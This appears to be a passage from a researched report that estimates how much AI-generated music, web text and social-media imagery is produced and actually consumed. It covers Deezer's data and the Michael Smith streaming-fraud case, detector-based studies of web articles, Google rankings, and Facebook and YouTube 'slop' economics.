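At the 85% fraud rate, someone who plays an hour of music a day, about 17 songs, would come across one AI track every two to six weeks. This estimate assumes that the 2025 fraud rate still held in 2026 and that the worst month was typical. If fraud was lower in most months, people listened to more AI music than this. The estimate also assumes that Deezer detects all bots and AI tracks. Undetected bots would make AI music's share of genuine listening look too high, while undetected AI tracks would make it look too low.

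On any of these assumptions, AI music's share of listening is far smaller than its share of uploads. Part of that gap would exist anyway, because new uploads compete with a catalogue of 120 million songs, according to Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*. A fairer test would compare AI's share of new uploads with its share of listening to new tracks.

Deezer also infers from the fake streams that people upload AI music mainly to commit fraud. Deezer (2025) quotes its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, calling fraud "the main driver". The data don't establish this, because fraudulent streams are concentrated on fraudsters' tracks, while a hobbyist's song with four plays adds as much to the upload count as a fraudster's song does. Most streams of AI music can be fake even if many uploaders are honest and get few plays.

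AI tracks don't account for most of the fraud either. Deezer classed 8% of all its streams in 2025 as fraudulent. If AI tracks had 3% of all streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, they made up 2.55 of those 8 percentage points, or about a third of the fraud. On the November figures, they made up less than a twentieth.

### Why anyone pays a bot to listen

*United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), a US Department of Justice indictment for streaming fraud, describes how streaming services usually pay rights holders. A service puts a fixed percentage of its revenue into a pool and divides it among rights holders in proportion to their streams. A subscriber pays the same each month however many songs they play, but each extra play slightly increases the rights holder's share of the pool.

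Suppose a month's pool is $1 million and subscribers play 200 million songs. Each play earns half a cent, so a band with a million plays gets $5,000. A fraudster then has bots play their own tracks 20 million times. The same $1 million now covers 220 million plays, at about 0.45 cents each. The fraudster collects roughly $91,000. The band still has a million plays, but its payment falls 9%, to about $4,545.

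Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, worked out his own version in an email to himself in October 2017. He had 52 cloud computing accounts, each running 20 bot accounts, and each bot could play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent each, those 661,440 daily plays would bring in $1.2 million a year. On these figures, one bot account earned about $95 a month, far more than a subscription costs. Smith cut the cost further by buying family plans. He paid with debit cards issued in the names of invented employees, and routed the bots through other networks so that their plays would not all seem to come from his house.

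Smith needed more songs, because hundreds of thousands of daily plays on a small catalogue would attract attention, and services removed tracks that drew too many plays. "We need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams," he wrote to two associates in October 2018. Spread over 100,000 songs, his daily total would come to fewer than seven plays each. That year he began buying songs from the head of an AI music company, who supplied thousands a week and told Smith that it was not music but "instant music". Smith gave the songs random titles, such as "Zygotic Washstands", and credited them to artists such as "Calm Baseball".

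The fraud had been running for a year before it used AI, which made it harder to detect. McEvoy (2025), in *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms*, makes the same point more generally. Streaming fraud is as old as streaming, but fraudsters used to loop a few tracks, which was easy to spot.

In April 2023 bots played Smith's songs 80.9 million times on YouTube Music, nearly nine times the figure for Taylor Swift's whole catalogue, according to Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs*. Prosecutors charged him in September 2024, and he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026. On 6 October a judge in New York sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) describes the case as the department's first criminal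 charge for music streaming fraud with AI. Smith must also give up about $8 million and serve two years of supervised release (Cowen, 2026, *Music Streaming Fraudster Gets 18 Months in Prison*).

Prosecutors had wanted nearly four years in prison. Smith's lawyers argued that he should avoid prison, partly because the scheme had hardly affected any artist, according to Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*. Prosecutors and industry groups disputed this. The lawyers had a point about individual artists. Smith's $8 million over about seven years is a little over $1 million a year, and recorded music earned more than $20 billion from streaming worldwide in 2024. At that rate, an artist who made $50,000 a year from streaming would have lost about $3 a year. No artist would have noticed so small a loss and complained, even though the losses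 together came to millions of dollars.

The total taken by all fraudsters is uncertain. McEvoy quotes Morgan Hayduk, whose company Beatdapp sells fraud detection, putting the loss at a billion dollars a year or more. Hayduk assumed that AI's share of uploads across the industry matched Deezer's at the time, 18%. But the royalty pool pays for streams, and AI's share of those was about 0.5% on Deezer later that year. If Deezer's 8% fraud rate applied everywhere, $1.6 billion would be at stake, and the services would have to miss more than half of the fraud for losses to reach a billion. Most of that fraud would also use human music.

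Deezer tries to make fake streaming unprofitable. It removes the fake streams it detects before dividing the royalty pool, and it pays much less for each user's plays beyond the first 1,000. A bot playing 636 songs a day would reach that threshold on its second day.

Fraud like Smith's takes income from musicians without competing for anyone's attention. But fake plays distort the data that recommender systems learn from, and McEvoy argues that this makes it harder for real artists to get heard.

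### Whether listeners are avoiding AI music

Deezer deliberately leaves every track it detects as AI-generated out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, so these tracks get almost no exposure in the places it controls. Listeners can still find them by searching, following a link or bringing them in from another service. The company attributes the tracks' low share of streams to this policy, which it says works by "drastically limiting their organic reach". The low share is therefore weak evidence that people have heard AI music and don't want it.

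In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2025), Deezer's research director, Manuel Moussallam, said the company took AI songs out of playlists partly to find out how many people were playing them by choice. He said Deezer had wondered whether a new musical scene was forming, or whether young people were switching to AI music, and had found neither. This is decent evidence that few people went looking for AI music, but it cannot show what they would do if AI songs appeared in their weekly mix. An unknown human singer whom Deezer never recommended would probably not get many plays either.

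Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that of about 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In an Ipsos poll of 6,672 streaming users in eight countries, 74% thought they had none. The two groups are different, and people who switch services may not be typical, but together the results strongly suggest that many listeners have AI tracks without knowing it.

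The 57% can be consistent with the 0.45% because it counts anyone with even one AI-generated track. If one saved track in 600 is AI-generated and these tracks are scattered at random, a person with 500 saved tracks has a 57% chance of owning at least one. One in 600 is 0.17%, near the bottom of the range for genuine listening on Deezer. With 200 saved tracks per person, the share would have to be about 0.4%, near the top. Some fans must have saved dozens, which would raise the average share. Even so, the switchers' playlists are consistent with AI music on other services reaching a great many people, a song or two at a time.

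A few AI acts have done much better than that. The Velvet Sundown passed a million Spotify streams within weeks in 2025, before it came out that the band's music, photographs and history were all AI-generated, according to Bain & Company's *In an AI age people still want the radio star*. At half a cent a play, a million streams is worth about $5,000. In November that year, "Walk my Walk", by an AI act called Breaking Rust, reached number one on a Billboard chart of country downloads, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Mississippi poet Telisha Jones uses the AI generator Suno to turn her own words into songs for an avatar, Xania Monet, which also charted and got a record deal reportedly worth millions. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* reports the deal and a survey by Luminate, a music data company, in which net opinion of AI in music fell from −13% to −20%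 between May and November 2025.

Listeners' stated opinions of AI music are mostly hostile, though less firmly than headlines suggest. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 45% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music and 40% said they would skip it without listening, but 66% would try it at least once. A year later, 41% wanted the filter and 61% would try it. The share of people who feared a loss of creativity rose from 64% to 67% over that year. About a third of the people Luminate surveyed did not care either way.

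Listeners are poor at identifying AI music by ear. Deezer's best-known finding is that 97% of 9,000 people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human one. If failing meant getting any of the three wrong, people tossing a coin for each song would have passed about 12.5% of the time, compared with the 3% who actually passed. In that case, something in those particular songs misled people, and another three songs might have given quite a different result. But it is fair to conclude that many listeners object to how AI music is made more than to how it sounds, and that they can't act on the objection without a label.

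### Services that let AI music in

Spotify is much larger than Deezer and does not exclude AI music as a class from recommendations, so its numbers would be a useful comparison. The figure people usually quote is from September 2025, when Spotify said it had removed over 75 million "spammy tracks" in twelve months, "a period marked by the explosion of generative AI tools". The statement, reproduced in BetaNews' *Spotify removes 75 million spam tracks and introduces stronger AI rules*, gives no count of AI-made tracks, so it can't be used for this comparison. The Quietus' *Spotify Removes 75 Million 'Spam' Tracks Amid AI Crackdown* nonetheless reported that all 75 million were AI-generated. The same article lists what Spotify's new spam filter would look for, including mass uploads, duplicates and artificially short tracks, none of which requires AI.

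Deezer's data allow a rough guess at how much of the spam Spotify removed was AI-generated. Deezer detected 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025. Distributors generally send the same music to all the big services, so if Spotify had received and removed all of those tracks, they would make up 18% of the 75 million. The true figure could be lower, since AI uploads were rarer in the twelve months Spotify counted, or higher, if people sent Spotify AI tracks that never reached Deezer. Either way, other kinds of spam probably made up most of the total.

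The services have settled on quite different policies.

| Service | Policy on fully AI-generated music |
|---|---|
| Deezer | Detects and labels it, and leaves it out of recommendations |
| Qobuz | Detects and labels it |
| Apple Music | Relies on record labels and distributors to disclose it |
| Spotify | Lets artists disclose it in a song's credits |
| Tidal | Labels it and pays no royalties for it |
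| Bandcamp | Bans it |

Fortune's *Spotify asks creators to label songs when they're AI generated* (2026) adds that Spotify now wants to make clear whether an artist's profile represents a real person. Disclosure works for artists who are happy to disclose, but the people who cause most of the trouble are the least likely to fill in the credits. People reporting flaws to curl soon stopped admitting that they had used AI. When a distributor told Smith in 2018 that several services had reported abuse, he answered that there was "absolutely no fraud".

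### Deletions, an off switch and one detector

Deezer has tightened its measures as AI uploads have grown. By April 2026 it had stopped storing high-resolution versions of AI tracks. In July it announced that it would delete AI tracks that had been used for fraud or that nobody had streamed for six months. On 13 October it promised that, before the end of 2026, it would add a switch that lets users remove AI tracks, albums and artists from their search results (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Search was the main route to AI music that Deezer had left open. The number of people who use the switch should be better evidence of demand than another survey, although through inertia some people who dislike AI music will never use it.

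These figures all come from Deezer and depend on its detector. Deezer has licensed the detector to other companies since January 2026, so it benefits commercially if the problem looks large and the detector looks accurate. It says the detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At those rates, the AI share of uploads would need almost no correction. But Deezer vouches for the detector mainly on the most popular generators, such as Suno and Udio, and like other detectors it may do worse on new ones. Deezer can also recommend AI songs that the detector misses, and it counts their plays as plays of human music.

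The published totals don't quite match either. Wendel says Deezer had excluded more than 42 million AI tracks from recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026. The 13.4 million from 2025, plus eight months at the peak rate of 90,000 a day, come to about 35 million. The other 7 million may be older tracks that the detector found in the catalogue, or the daily figures may be too low.

False positives should be few. At 90,000 human tracks a day, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would wrongly flag up to nine a day, or about 3,300 a year. Deezer applies the label to whole albums to reduce mistakes. A mislabeled musician drops out of recommendations, which makes their songs more likely to go six months without a play. Under the July policy, Deezer can then delete those songs.

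## Web articles: how many are written by AI and how many are read

Nobody has a complete record of what is published and read on the web, as Deezer does for the tracks it receives and their plays. Researchers have to estimate how much of the web is machine-written from samples of public archives, and they know even less about what people read. Nearly all the data come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies billions of public pages roughly once a month, and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which keeps dated copies of pages. The best-known estimate from Common Crawl is that AI writes about half of new articles, while the one from the Wayback Machine is about a third of new pages.

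### Half of new articles or a third of new pages

The higher figure comes from Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026. Graphite randomly sampled 55,400 English pages from Common Crawl. Each had at least 100 words, a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026, and hidden markup that identified it as an article. Three detectors (Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero) classified every page, and Graphite averaged the results. It counted an article as primarily AI-generated if AI had written or helped to write most of it, though GPTZero gives only one verdict per article. The share reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, then 49.6% in early 2025, 50.9% in late 2025 and 49.9% in early 2026.

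Graphite is a marketing agency that helps companies get found in search engines, so it has a commercial interest in what people believe about AI articles. It has published its classifications without the web addresses, so outsiders can check its arithmetic but not the articles.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports the lower figure, that about 35% of new web pages were AI-generated or AI-assisted by the first half of 2025. The researchers, from Imperial College London, Stanford and the Internet Archive, sampled pages that the Wayback Machine first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They aimed for 10,000 addresses a month, with no more than one from any site. They ran the longest paragraph of each English page through the AI-text detector Pangram, leaving out paragraphs with fewer than 100 words.

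Most of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. Suppose nine bloggers each write ten articles, and one company generates ninety. Graphite's method would give a figure of about half, the share of articles that are AI-generated, while the one-page-per-site rule would push the result towards one in ten, the share of sites that are. Graphite also counted only articles and lists, which companies generate to attract search traffic, while the other sample included any page with a long enough paragraph.

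The threshold and the detector matter less. Counting AI-assisted pages should make the 35% higher than a count of mostly AI-generated pages, but Pangram found AI-assisted text in only 1.9% of Graphite's articles. Graphite's three detectors, including Pangram, showed similar trends.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

The Rogan–Gladen correction for detector error, introduced earlier, subtracts the false positive rate from the flagged share and divides the result by 100% minus both error rates. Graphite's two studies show its effect. The first, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, used a single detector, Surfer, and put the share a year after ChatGPT's launch at 39%. The second used three newer detectors and put it at 35.9%. Surfer had flagged 4.2% of articles published before the launch, almost all of which people must have written, and had missed 0.6% of articles that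 Graphite generated itself. The newer detectors wrongly flagged 1.7% on average and missed 1.1%.

| Graphite study | Flagged | Calculation | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Surfer | 39.0% | (39.0 − 4.2) ÷ (100 − 4.2 − 0.6) | 36.6% |
| 2026, three detectors | 35.9% | (35.9 − 1.7) ÷ (100 − 1.7 − 1.1) | 35.2% |

The correction more than halves the disagreement, from 3.1 points to 1.4. It barely changes the latest figure, which goes from 49.9% to 49.6%.

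Graphite may underestimate how many AI articles the detectors miss. It tested them on unedited articles that three current models wrote from short summaries, but real publishers can reword a draft. If the detectors miss 10% of AI articles, the true AI share in early 2026 was about 55%.

Dolezal and colleagues tested Pangram on 20 AI-generated and 20 human texts of each length, and it made no mistakes on texts longer than 50 words. With only 20 AI texts at each length, a detector that misses one in ten would still detect all 20 about 12% of the time. If Pangram missed that many, the 35% estimate would rise to 39%. False positives are less of a worry, because Pangram flagged almost nothing from the months before ChatGPT.

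In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set a free version of Pangram to flag 1% of human test texts. It flagged 4.5% of real English pages from before 2022, and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. They therefore measured false positives on the old web pages. Translation also complicates detection, because a person may write an article that software then translates. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the documentation for a newer Pangram model lists AI translations as outside its scope.

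### New pages and all pages

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl for the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. In July 2026, 10% of pages, including those that predate ChatGPT, showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's launch, the share was 35%. The 35% figure relies on pages that carry a publication date. Only 10–15% do, and Pew acknowledges in its notes on method that they may not be typical.

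Visokay and colleagues made the largest estimate, from 5.1 million pages in every language. They corrected for detector error and concluded that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

| Study | What it counts | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles and lists, if mostly AI | Early 2026 | 50% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, one per site | Mid-2025 | 35% |
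| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's launch | July 2026 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with at least 500 characters of text | August 2026 | 24% |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile, especially as Visokay and colleagues put the share for English-only pages even higher, at 33%. The results differ partly because Visokay and colleagues left out pages with hardly any text, such as menus and login screens, and adjusted for AI text that the detector misses. But they estimate that their detector would flag 13–19% of all English pages before any correction, which is still more than 10%. The true share of existing pages written by AI is therefore less certain than either study's precise figure suggests.

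All four teams also used some version of Pangram, so the five rows aren't independent measurements. If Pangram consistently misjudges some kinds of text, that error affects every row in the table. The company gave Dolezal's team a research grant after they had chosen its detector, and gave Visokay's team free credits. Both teams say this support didn't influence their work.

AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to them. Among the few hundred highest-scoring sites, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the lowest group, which includes the sites of dog walkers, roofing firms and pizza restaurants. The share was 5.8% for government sites and 29.5% for .com sites.

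PageRank can be read as the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on each site. Weighting each group's AI share by its share of that time suggests that this person would land on AI text about 16–21% of the time, a little less than the 24% of pages that contain it. Real readers don't click at random, so this is at best a crude estimate of exposure.

### What the new text is like

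Dolezal and colleagues also asked 853 American adults whether they agreed with six common complaints about AI text, then measured something related to each complaint in their monthly samples. To measure the similarity of ideas, they used a model to turn each page into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared pages in pairs. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the month's AI share.

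| Complaint | Adults who agreed | Correlation with AI share | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas is shrinking | 61% | 0.47 | Yes |
| Writing is artificially cheerful | 72% | 0.56 | Yes |
| False information is more common | 65% or 75% | −0.19 | No |
| Articles link less to outside sources | 70% | −0.12 | No |
| Texts are longer and emptier | 61% | −0.02 | No |
| Individual styles are disappearing | 83% | 0.24 | No |

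(The published answers on false information add up to 110%, so one of them is probably ten points too high.)

The public was right about two of the six beliefs. AI pages scored about twice as high for positive sentiment as human pages, and they were 33% more similar to one another, although both kinds were very diverse. The correlations are weaker evidence than these direct comparisons, because AI's share rose almost steadily over the period and would correlate with anything else that changed steadily.

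The findings of no effect are weaker still. With 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a modest effect. The test for falsehood was especially small. Fifty people each checked claims from five articles, and some articles went to more than one person, which leaves about six articles a month. That is too few to reveal a gradual rise in errors, so the failure to find more falsehood is not very reassuring.

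For style, the researchers compared which three-character sequences appeared in each pair of pages, a crude test that could miss shared habits of phrasing. Bestvater and colleagues counted such habits directly in pages published since ChatGPT's launch. Between 2023 and 2026, em dashes became about twice as frequent, and "it's not just X, it's Y" became nearly three times as frequent, though it remained rare. The 83% who thought that styles were converging may therefore have noticed a real change.

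But people also agreed with complaints that the data did not support. Excluding neutral answers, 91% of those with an unfavourable view of AI agreed with the complaints, compared with 71% of the rest. All six statements were criticisms, and survey respondents tend to agree with statements they are shown. People also judge by the pages they happen to read, which are not a random sample of the web.

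### What Google shows

Google lists far fewer AI articles than publishers produce. For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, the agency Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025 and ran the articles through Surfer's AI detector. The detector classified 14% of the articles as mostly AI-written, but only 7% of those in first place. Graphite then randomly picked one AI article and one human article from the results for terms that returned both, and the human articles tended to rank higher. AI articles made up 18% of the sources cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine.

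Detector error matters more here than for new articles, because false positives make up a larger part of a small number. Correcting for Surfer's error rates lowers AI's share of Google's results from 14% to about 10%, and its share of first-place results from 7% to about 3%. AI was by then writing about half of new articles, so its share of Google's results was about a fifth of its share of new articles.

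That comparison exaggerates how much Google filters out. Google's search results include articles from before ChatGPT, just as Deezer's listeners can choose from decades of recordings. Graphite did not separate old articles from new ones. Its count also leaves out the AI-written answers that Google now places above many results, so people who search see more AI text than 10% implies.

Since March 2024, Google's spam policies have prohibited "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help users. Sites that break the rule can rank lower or disappear from the results. The rule applies whether people, software or both wrote the pages, so it allows AI-written pages that are useful.

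Google's rule concerns purpose, so a low AI share in the results doesn't prove that Google enforces it well. A search engine that just favoured well-linked sites would also show little AI text, because most AI text is on sites with few links. A new site with no reputation ranks badly whether a person or an AI writes it.

The filter also sometimes fails. Two months before the new rule, the technology site 404 Media reported that Google News was promoting sites that used AI to mass-produce copies of other outlets' stories. Some subjects also have much more AI text than others. In Graphite's data, articles that were more than 90% AI-written made up 4.5% of the results on food and 14.1% on productivity.

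AI search engines may filter even less. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources these engines cite, reports that Pangram classed 58 of 105 articles as highly likely to be AI-generated. That is 55%, three times the 18% Graphite found for ChatGPT and no better than picking new articles at random. The audit is too small to give a typical rate, but Graphite's figure may be too low for 2026.

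Nobody has published how much of the attention to web articles goes to AI-written ones. Graphite suspects that AI articles get less traffic than human ones but has not measured it. Since people click the first few results far more than the rest, AI articles probably receive less than a tenth of the visits from Google's ordinary results. This estimate doesn't cover readers who arrive through social media or a link in a message.

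### Why the share levelled off

AI's share of new articles rose by about 36 percentage points in the first year after ChatGPT's launch and 12 in the second, and has stayed close to 50% since early 2025. Graphite thinks growth stalled because publishers found that AI articles do badly in search. That is plausible, and the timing roughly fits Google's change of policy. But the conclusion also suits Graphite, an agency whose business depends on companies being unable to rank well in search with a chatbot alone. And an AI article costs so little that a few visits may pay for it, so poor rankings alone would not necessarily stop publishers from producing more.

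The share of AI-written articles may also have levelled off because publishers willing to have AI write their articles started doing so within two years, and the others have reasons not to. Or the real share may still be growing while the detectable share is not, because writers now edit AI drafts more or use AI for only parts of an article. Graphite did not test its detectors on edited drafts.

The archive might also affect the measured share of AI articles. Common Crawl changed its crawling policy during these years to combat link spam, according to Visokay and colleagues, and a crawler that avoids spam may collect fewer mass-produced articles. Paywalls raise the share, because Common Crawl collects less of the journalism behind them.

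The levelling off may be limited to articles. If AI's share of new pages stayed constant, its share of all pages would grow more slowly each year. For example, if a web of 1,000 human-written pages gains 100 pages a year, half of them AI-written, the AI share of all pages rises to 4.5%, then 8.3%, then 11.5%, so the yearly gain shrinks from 4.5 points to 3.2. But Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages grew faster over time, by 4.6 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

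The first period includes months when hardly anyone published AI text, which explains part of the difference. The rest may come from pages that Graphite doesn't count, such as a roofing firm's description of its services, and from old pages that their owners have rewritten with AI. Visokay and colleagues warn that their result depends on the assumption that the detector's error rates have changed only once since 2022. When they let the rates drift freely in a trial run, the estimated final AI share fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on the settings, and the estimates showed a late decline instead of growth.

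A steady share also doesn't show whether people are writing less. Deezer's daily counts can show this for music, but Graphite publishes only percentages. An even split could mean that people publish as many articles as before and an equal number of AI articles has been added, or that people publish half as many and AI articles have replaced the rest. Only in the second case would AI articles be crowding out human ones.

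### The forecast of 90% by 2026

Before these measurements, the most quoted number about AI on the web was a forecast that 90% of online content would be AI-made by 2026. People usually attribute it to Europol, the European Union's police agency, but Europol did no calculation of its own in the report they cite. *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes, says that "experts estimate" that the share "may" be "as much as 90%". Its footnote cites only *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, a book by the writer Nina Schick published in 2020, before ChatGPT was released.

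News coverage soon dropped the qualifications. The headline of Harrison's *Experts*, a news article about the report, stated that 90% of online content "will be" AI-generated by 2026. Three years later, Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) described the figure as Europol's own estimate.

For text, Europol's forecast was wrong. With 2026 nearly over, the highest measured share is half of new English articles, and estimates for all pages run from 10% to 24%. Even if the share of all pages kept growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, it would take about eight more years to reach 90%. However, the forecast covered all media "generated or manipulated" with AI, which could include a phone photo that software has sharpened. Nobody has measured how much online content fits that definition.

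The forecast has since moved to 2030. *Dream machine* (2026) repeats a prediction that between 90% and 99% of online content will be AI-generated or AI-assisted by then. Adding "AI-assisted" makes the new version much easier to fulfil, since it could come true if nearly everyone used a chatbot to check their grammar, even with no more articles published than today.

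## Facebook, YouTube and TikTok: AI images and video in recommended feeds

People searching the web choose from a list of results, but a recommender system selects most of what they see in a social media feed. In early 2024, many Facebook users found their feeds full of pictures of Jesus with a body made of shrimp. Few of them had searched for such pictures or followed the accounts that posted them. Amused users called the pictures "Shrimp Jesus", and the name came to stand for a wider genre of AI images, including log cabins and children beside sculptures they had supposedly carved.

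### What the Facebook Pages gained

In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied 125 Facebook Pages (the public profiles that businesses, bands and churches use) that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. They searched for captions that many Pages had copied from each other, such as "Made it with my own hands", and then looked for other Pages linked to those. They judged by eye whether images were AI-generated, looking for hands with too many fingers and long runs of pictures in one style.

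The median Page had 81,000 followers. The average was 146,681, because a few Pages were very large. Cabins and houses appeared on 43 Pages, children on 28, wood carvings on 19 and Jesus on 13. A picture of Jesus as a crab, with other crabs worshipping him, drew 209,000 reactions and more than 4,000 comments.

Outsiders can rarely see how many people a Facebook post reached, because Facebook publishes view counts only for the 20 most-viewed posts of each quarter. In the third quarter of 2023, one of those posts was an AI-generated image of a kitchen with 40 million views, posted by a Page that used to be about cooking. DiResta and Goldstein estimate that the images they studied received hundreds of millions of views in total.

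Spam Pages used the images to attract people and put a link in the first comment, usually to a website full of ads. Scam Pages pretended to sell the objects in the images or tried to get personal details from people who commented. Other Pages collected followers and did nothing clearly deceptive except fail to disclose that the images were AI-generated. DiResta and Goldstein did not interview the owners of these Pages, so they could not be sure why the owners wanted followers.

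Some operators stole Pages to get their existing audiences. Fifty of the 125 Pages had changed their names, often from an unrelated subject. One belonged to a touring band with about 9,400 followers until 29 December 2023, when it became "Life Nature" and started to post AI images. It gained more than 300,000 followers in the first week after the change, and the band's booking agent said that somebody had hacked it. Some of those followers were probably fake, so the follower counts may overstate the real audience.

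Many commenters thought the pictures were photographs, and some congratulated a child on a painting, though both were AI-generated. Others posted warnings. Facebook marked one image as false after the fact-checking site Congo Check examined it, but dozens of similar images carried no label.

These results show that AI images could reach very large audiences, but they don't measure what share of the content people saw on Facebook was AI-generated. DiResta and Goldstein searched for Pages that posted many AI images, so they would have missed Pages whose owners hid their use of AI better. Their sample was also overwhelmingly in English.

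### From a cheap picture to an income

A picture earns nothing until strangers see it. Platforms keep the details of their recommender systems secret, but the process works roughly like this:

1. The owner types a prompt and posts the result, ideally on a Page that already has followers.
2. The recommender system shows the post to a limited number of people and records who stops, likes, comments or shares.
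3. From those reactions, it predicts how other users would respond. Pictures that ask for praise do well at this point, because every "Beautiful!" in the comments counts as a reaction.
4. If the prediction is good, the system shows the post to people who have never heard of the Page, and their reactions feed into the next prediction.
5. The owner makes money from the views, through advertising on a linked website, a sale, or a payment from the platform.
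6. The owner drops the kinds of picture that failed and posts more of the kinds that worked.

Recommendations to non-followers are fairly new on Facebook, which used to show people mainly posts from their friends, their groups and the Pages they followed. Posts from sources a user had no connection to rose from 8% of feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023, according to Meta figures that DiResta and Goldstein collected. AI did not cause the rise, which covers every kind of post and began before image generators became popular. But the change let a Page with few followers reach millions of people.

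Creator payments from platforms let people earn money from their posts without linking to a website or selling anything. YouTube gives channels a share of advertising income once they have enough subscribers and views. Meta ran several payment schemes for Facebook, including bonuses for popular posts, and in October 2024 began merging them into one that covers photos and text as well as video. In his annual letter, *From the CEO* (2026), YouTube chief executive Neal Mohan says the company paid creators, artists and media companies over $100 billion in four years.

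The journalist Max Read told the *Guardian* that most slop producers live in places such as Ukraine, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Vietnam, where the median wage is lower than what YouTube can pay, The Decoder reports. One maker of AI videos, surnamed Garilao, told a reporter that he had earned $9,000 in his best month. His channel had nearly 600,000 subscribers and nearly 500 million views, according to Michigan Public. He used to mind when people called his videos slop, but now he thanks them because hostile comments also count as engagement.

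Published estimates of what slop channels earn are much higher, and probably too high. The best known are in the *AI Slop Report* from Kapwing, a company that sells online video-editing software. Using data from October 2025, the report estimates that Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a realistic monkey in human situations, earned $4.25 million a year from videos with 2.07 billion views, or about $2 per thousand views. The $4.25 million is the midpoint of a range from Social Blade, a website that guesses income from view counts.

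At $2 per thousand views, Garilao's videos would have earned about $1 million. His best month brought in $9,000, and at that rate he would have needed more than nine years to make that much. He is only one person, but short videos generally pay far less per view than long ones, so other channels with billions of short-video views probably earn much less than the estimates too. There is still an incentive to make these videos, since $9,000 in a month is very good pay for videos that take minutes to make.

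### Guessing what the algorithm will promote

In *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms* (404 Media, 2025), the journalist Jason Koebler compares slop makers to a hacker who tries every four-digit PIN until one works. He argues that they post huge numbers of videos until the ranking system promotes one, so their intended audience is "social media and search algorithms, not human beings". His example, an 11-second clip of a creature that turns into a spider and then into a nightmarish giraffe in a shopping mall, had 362 million views.

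Unlike the denial-of-service attack that curl's inbox resembled, a brute-force attack leaves the system working, and the attacker benefits from that.

Suppose one video in a thousand becomes a hit. Someone who posts ten AI videos a day, or 3,650 a year, can expect three or four hits a year, while someone who films and edits one video a week, or 52 a year, can expect one hit about every 19 years.

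| Maker | Videos a year | Chance that any one video is a hit | Chance of at least one hit in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI account, ten a day | 3,650 | 1 in 1,000 | 97% |
| Human, one a week | 52 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| Human whose videos are ten times as likely to be hits | 52 | 1 in 100 | 41% |

Each of the careful human maker's videos is much more likely to be a hit, but the maker's overall chance of a hit is still less than half the AI account's. These odds are invented, but the pattern holds whenever videos cost almost nothing to make and failures carry no penalty. The AI account's advantage would be much smaller if the platform penalised accounts for every ignored video.

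Slop makers also have an advantage over hackers guessing a PIN, who learn from a wrong guess only that it is wrong. When a video gets 5,000 views instead of 50, its maker knows to try something similar. Jiaru Tang, who studied slop makers with colleagues at Australia's ADM+S Centre, argues that the work is still creative, but that the creativity shifts towards quickly testing and adjusting content for the algorithm.

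Koebler's claim that people are not the audience goes too far. A ranking system promotes videos that people have watched or that it predicts they will watch. The spider-giraffe video would not have spread if its first viewers had all swiped past. The word "attack" suggests that the system was tricked into acting against its purpose, but a system built to find whatever holds people's attention for 11 seconds had probably done its job. View counts cannot show whether viewers were glad they had watched.

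Koebler also came across hours-long YouTube videos with titles such as "Unusual Medieval Cures for Common Illnesses", which he played to fall asleep. He later realised that they were AI-generated, and 404 Media reported that such videos were drowning out historians who spend weeks or months on research and scripts. This is plausible, since a three-hour video can fill a whole evening's listening, but confirming it would require the historians' view counts from before and after the AI videos spread.

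### Two new accounts

In October 2025, Kapwing researchers tried to measure what the algorithms show people by opening a new YouTube account and looking at the first 500 Shorts (vertical short videos). They classed 104 (21%) as AI-generated and 165 (33%) as "brainrot", meaning compulsive, nonsensical videos that are often, but not always, made with AI. The headline figure of "21–33%" combines these two counts, which overlap to an unknown extent.

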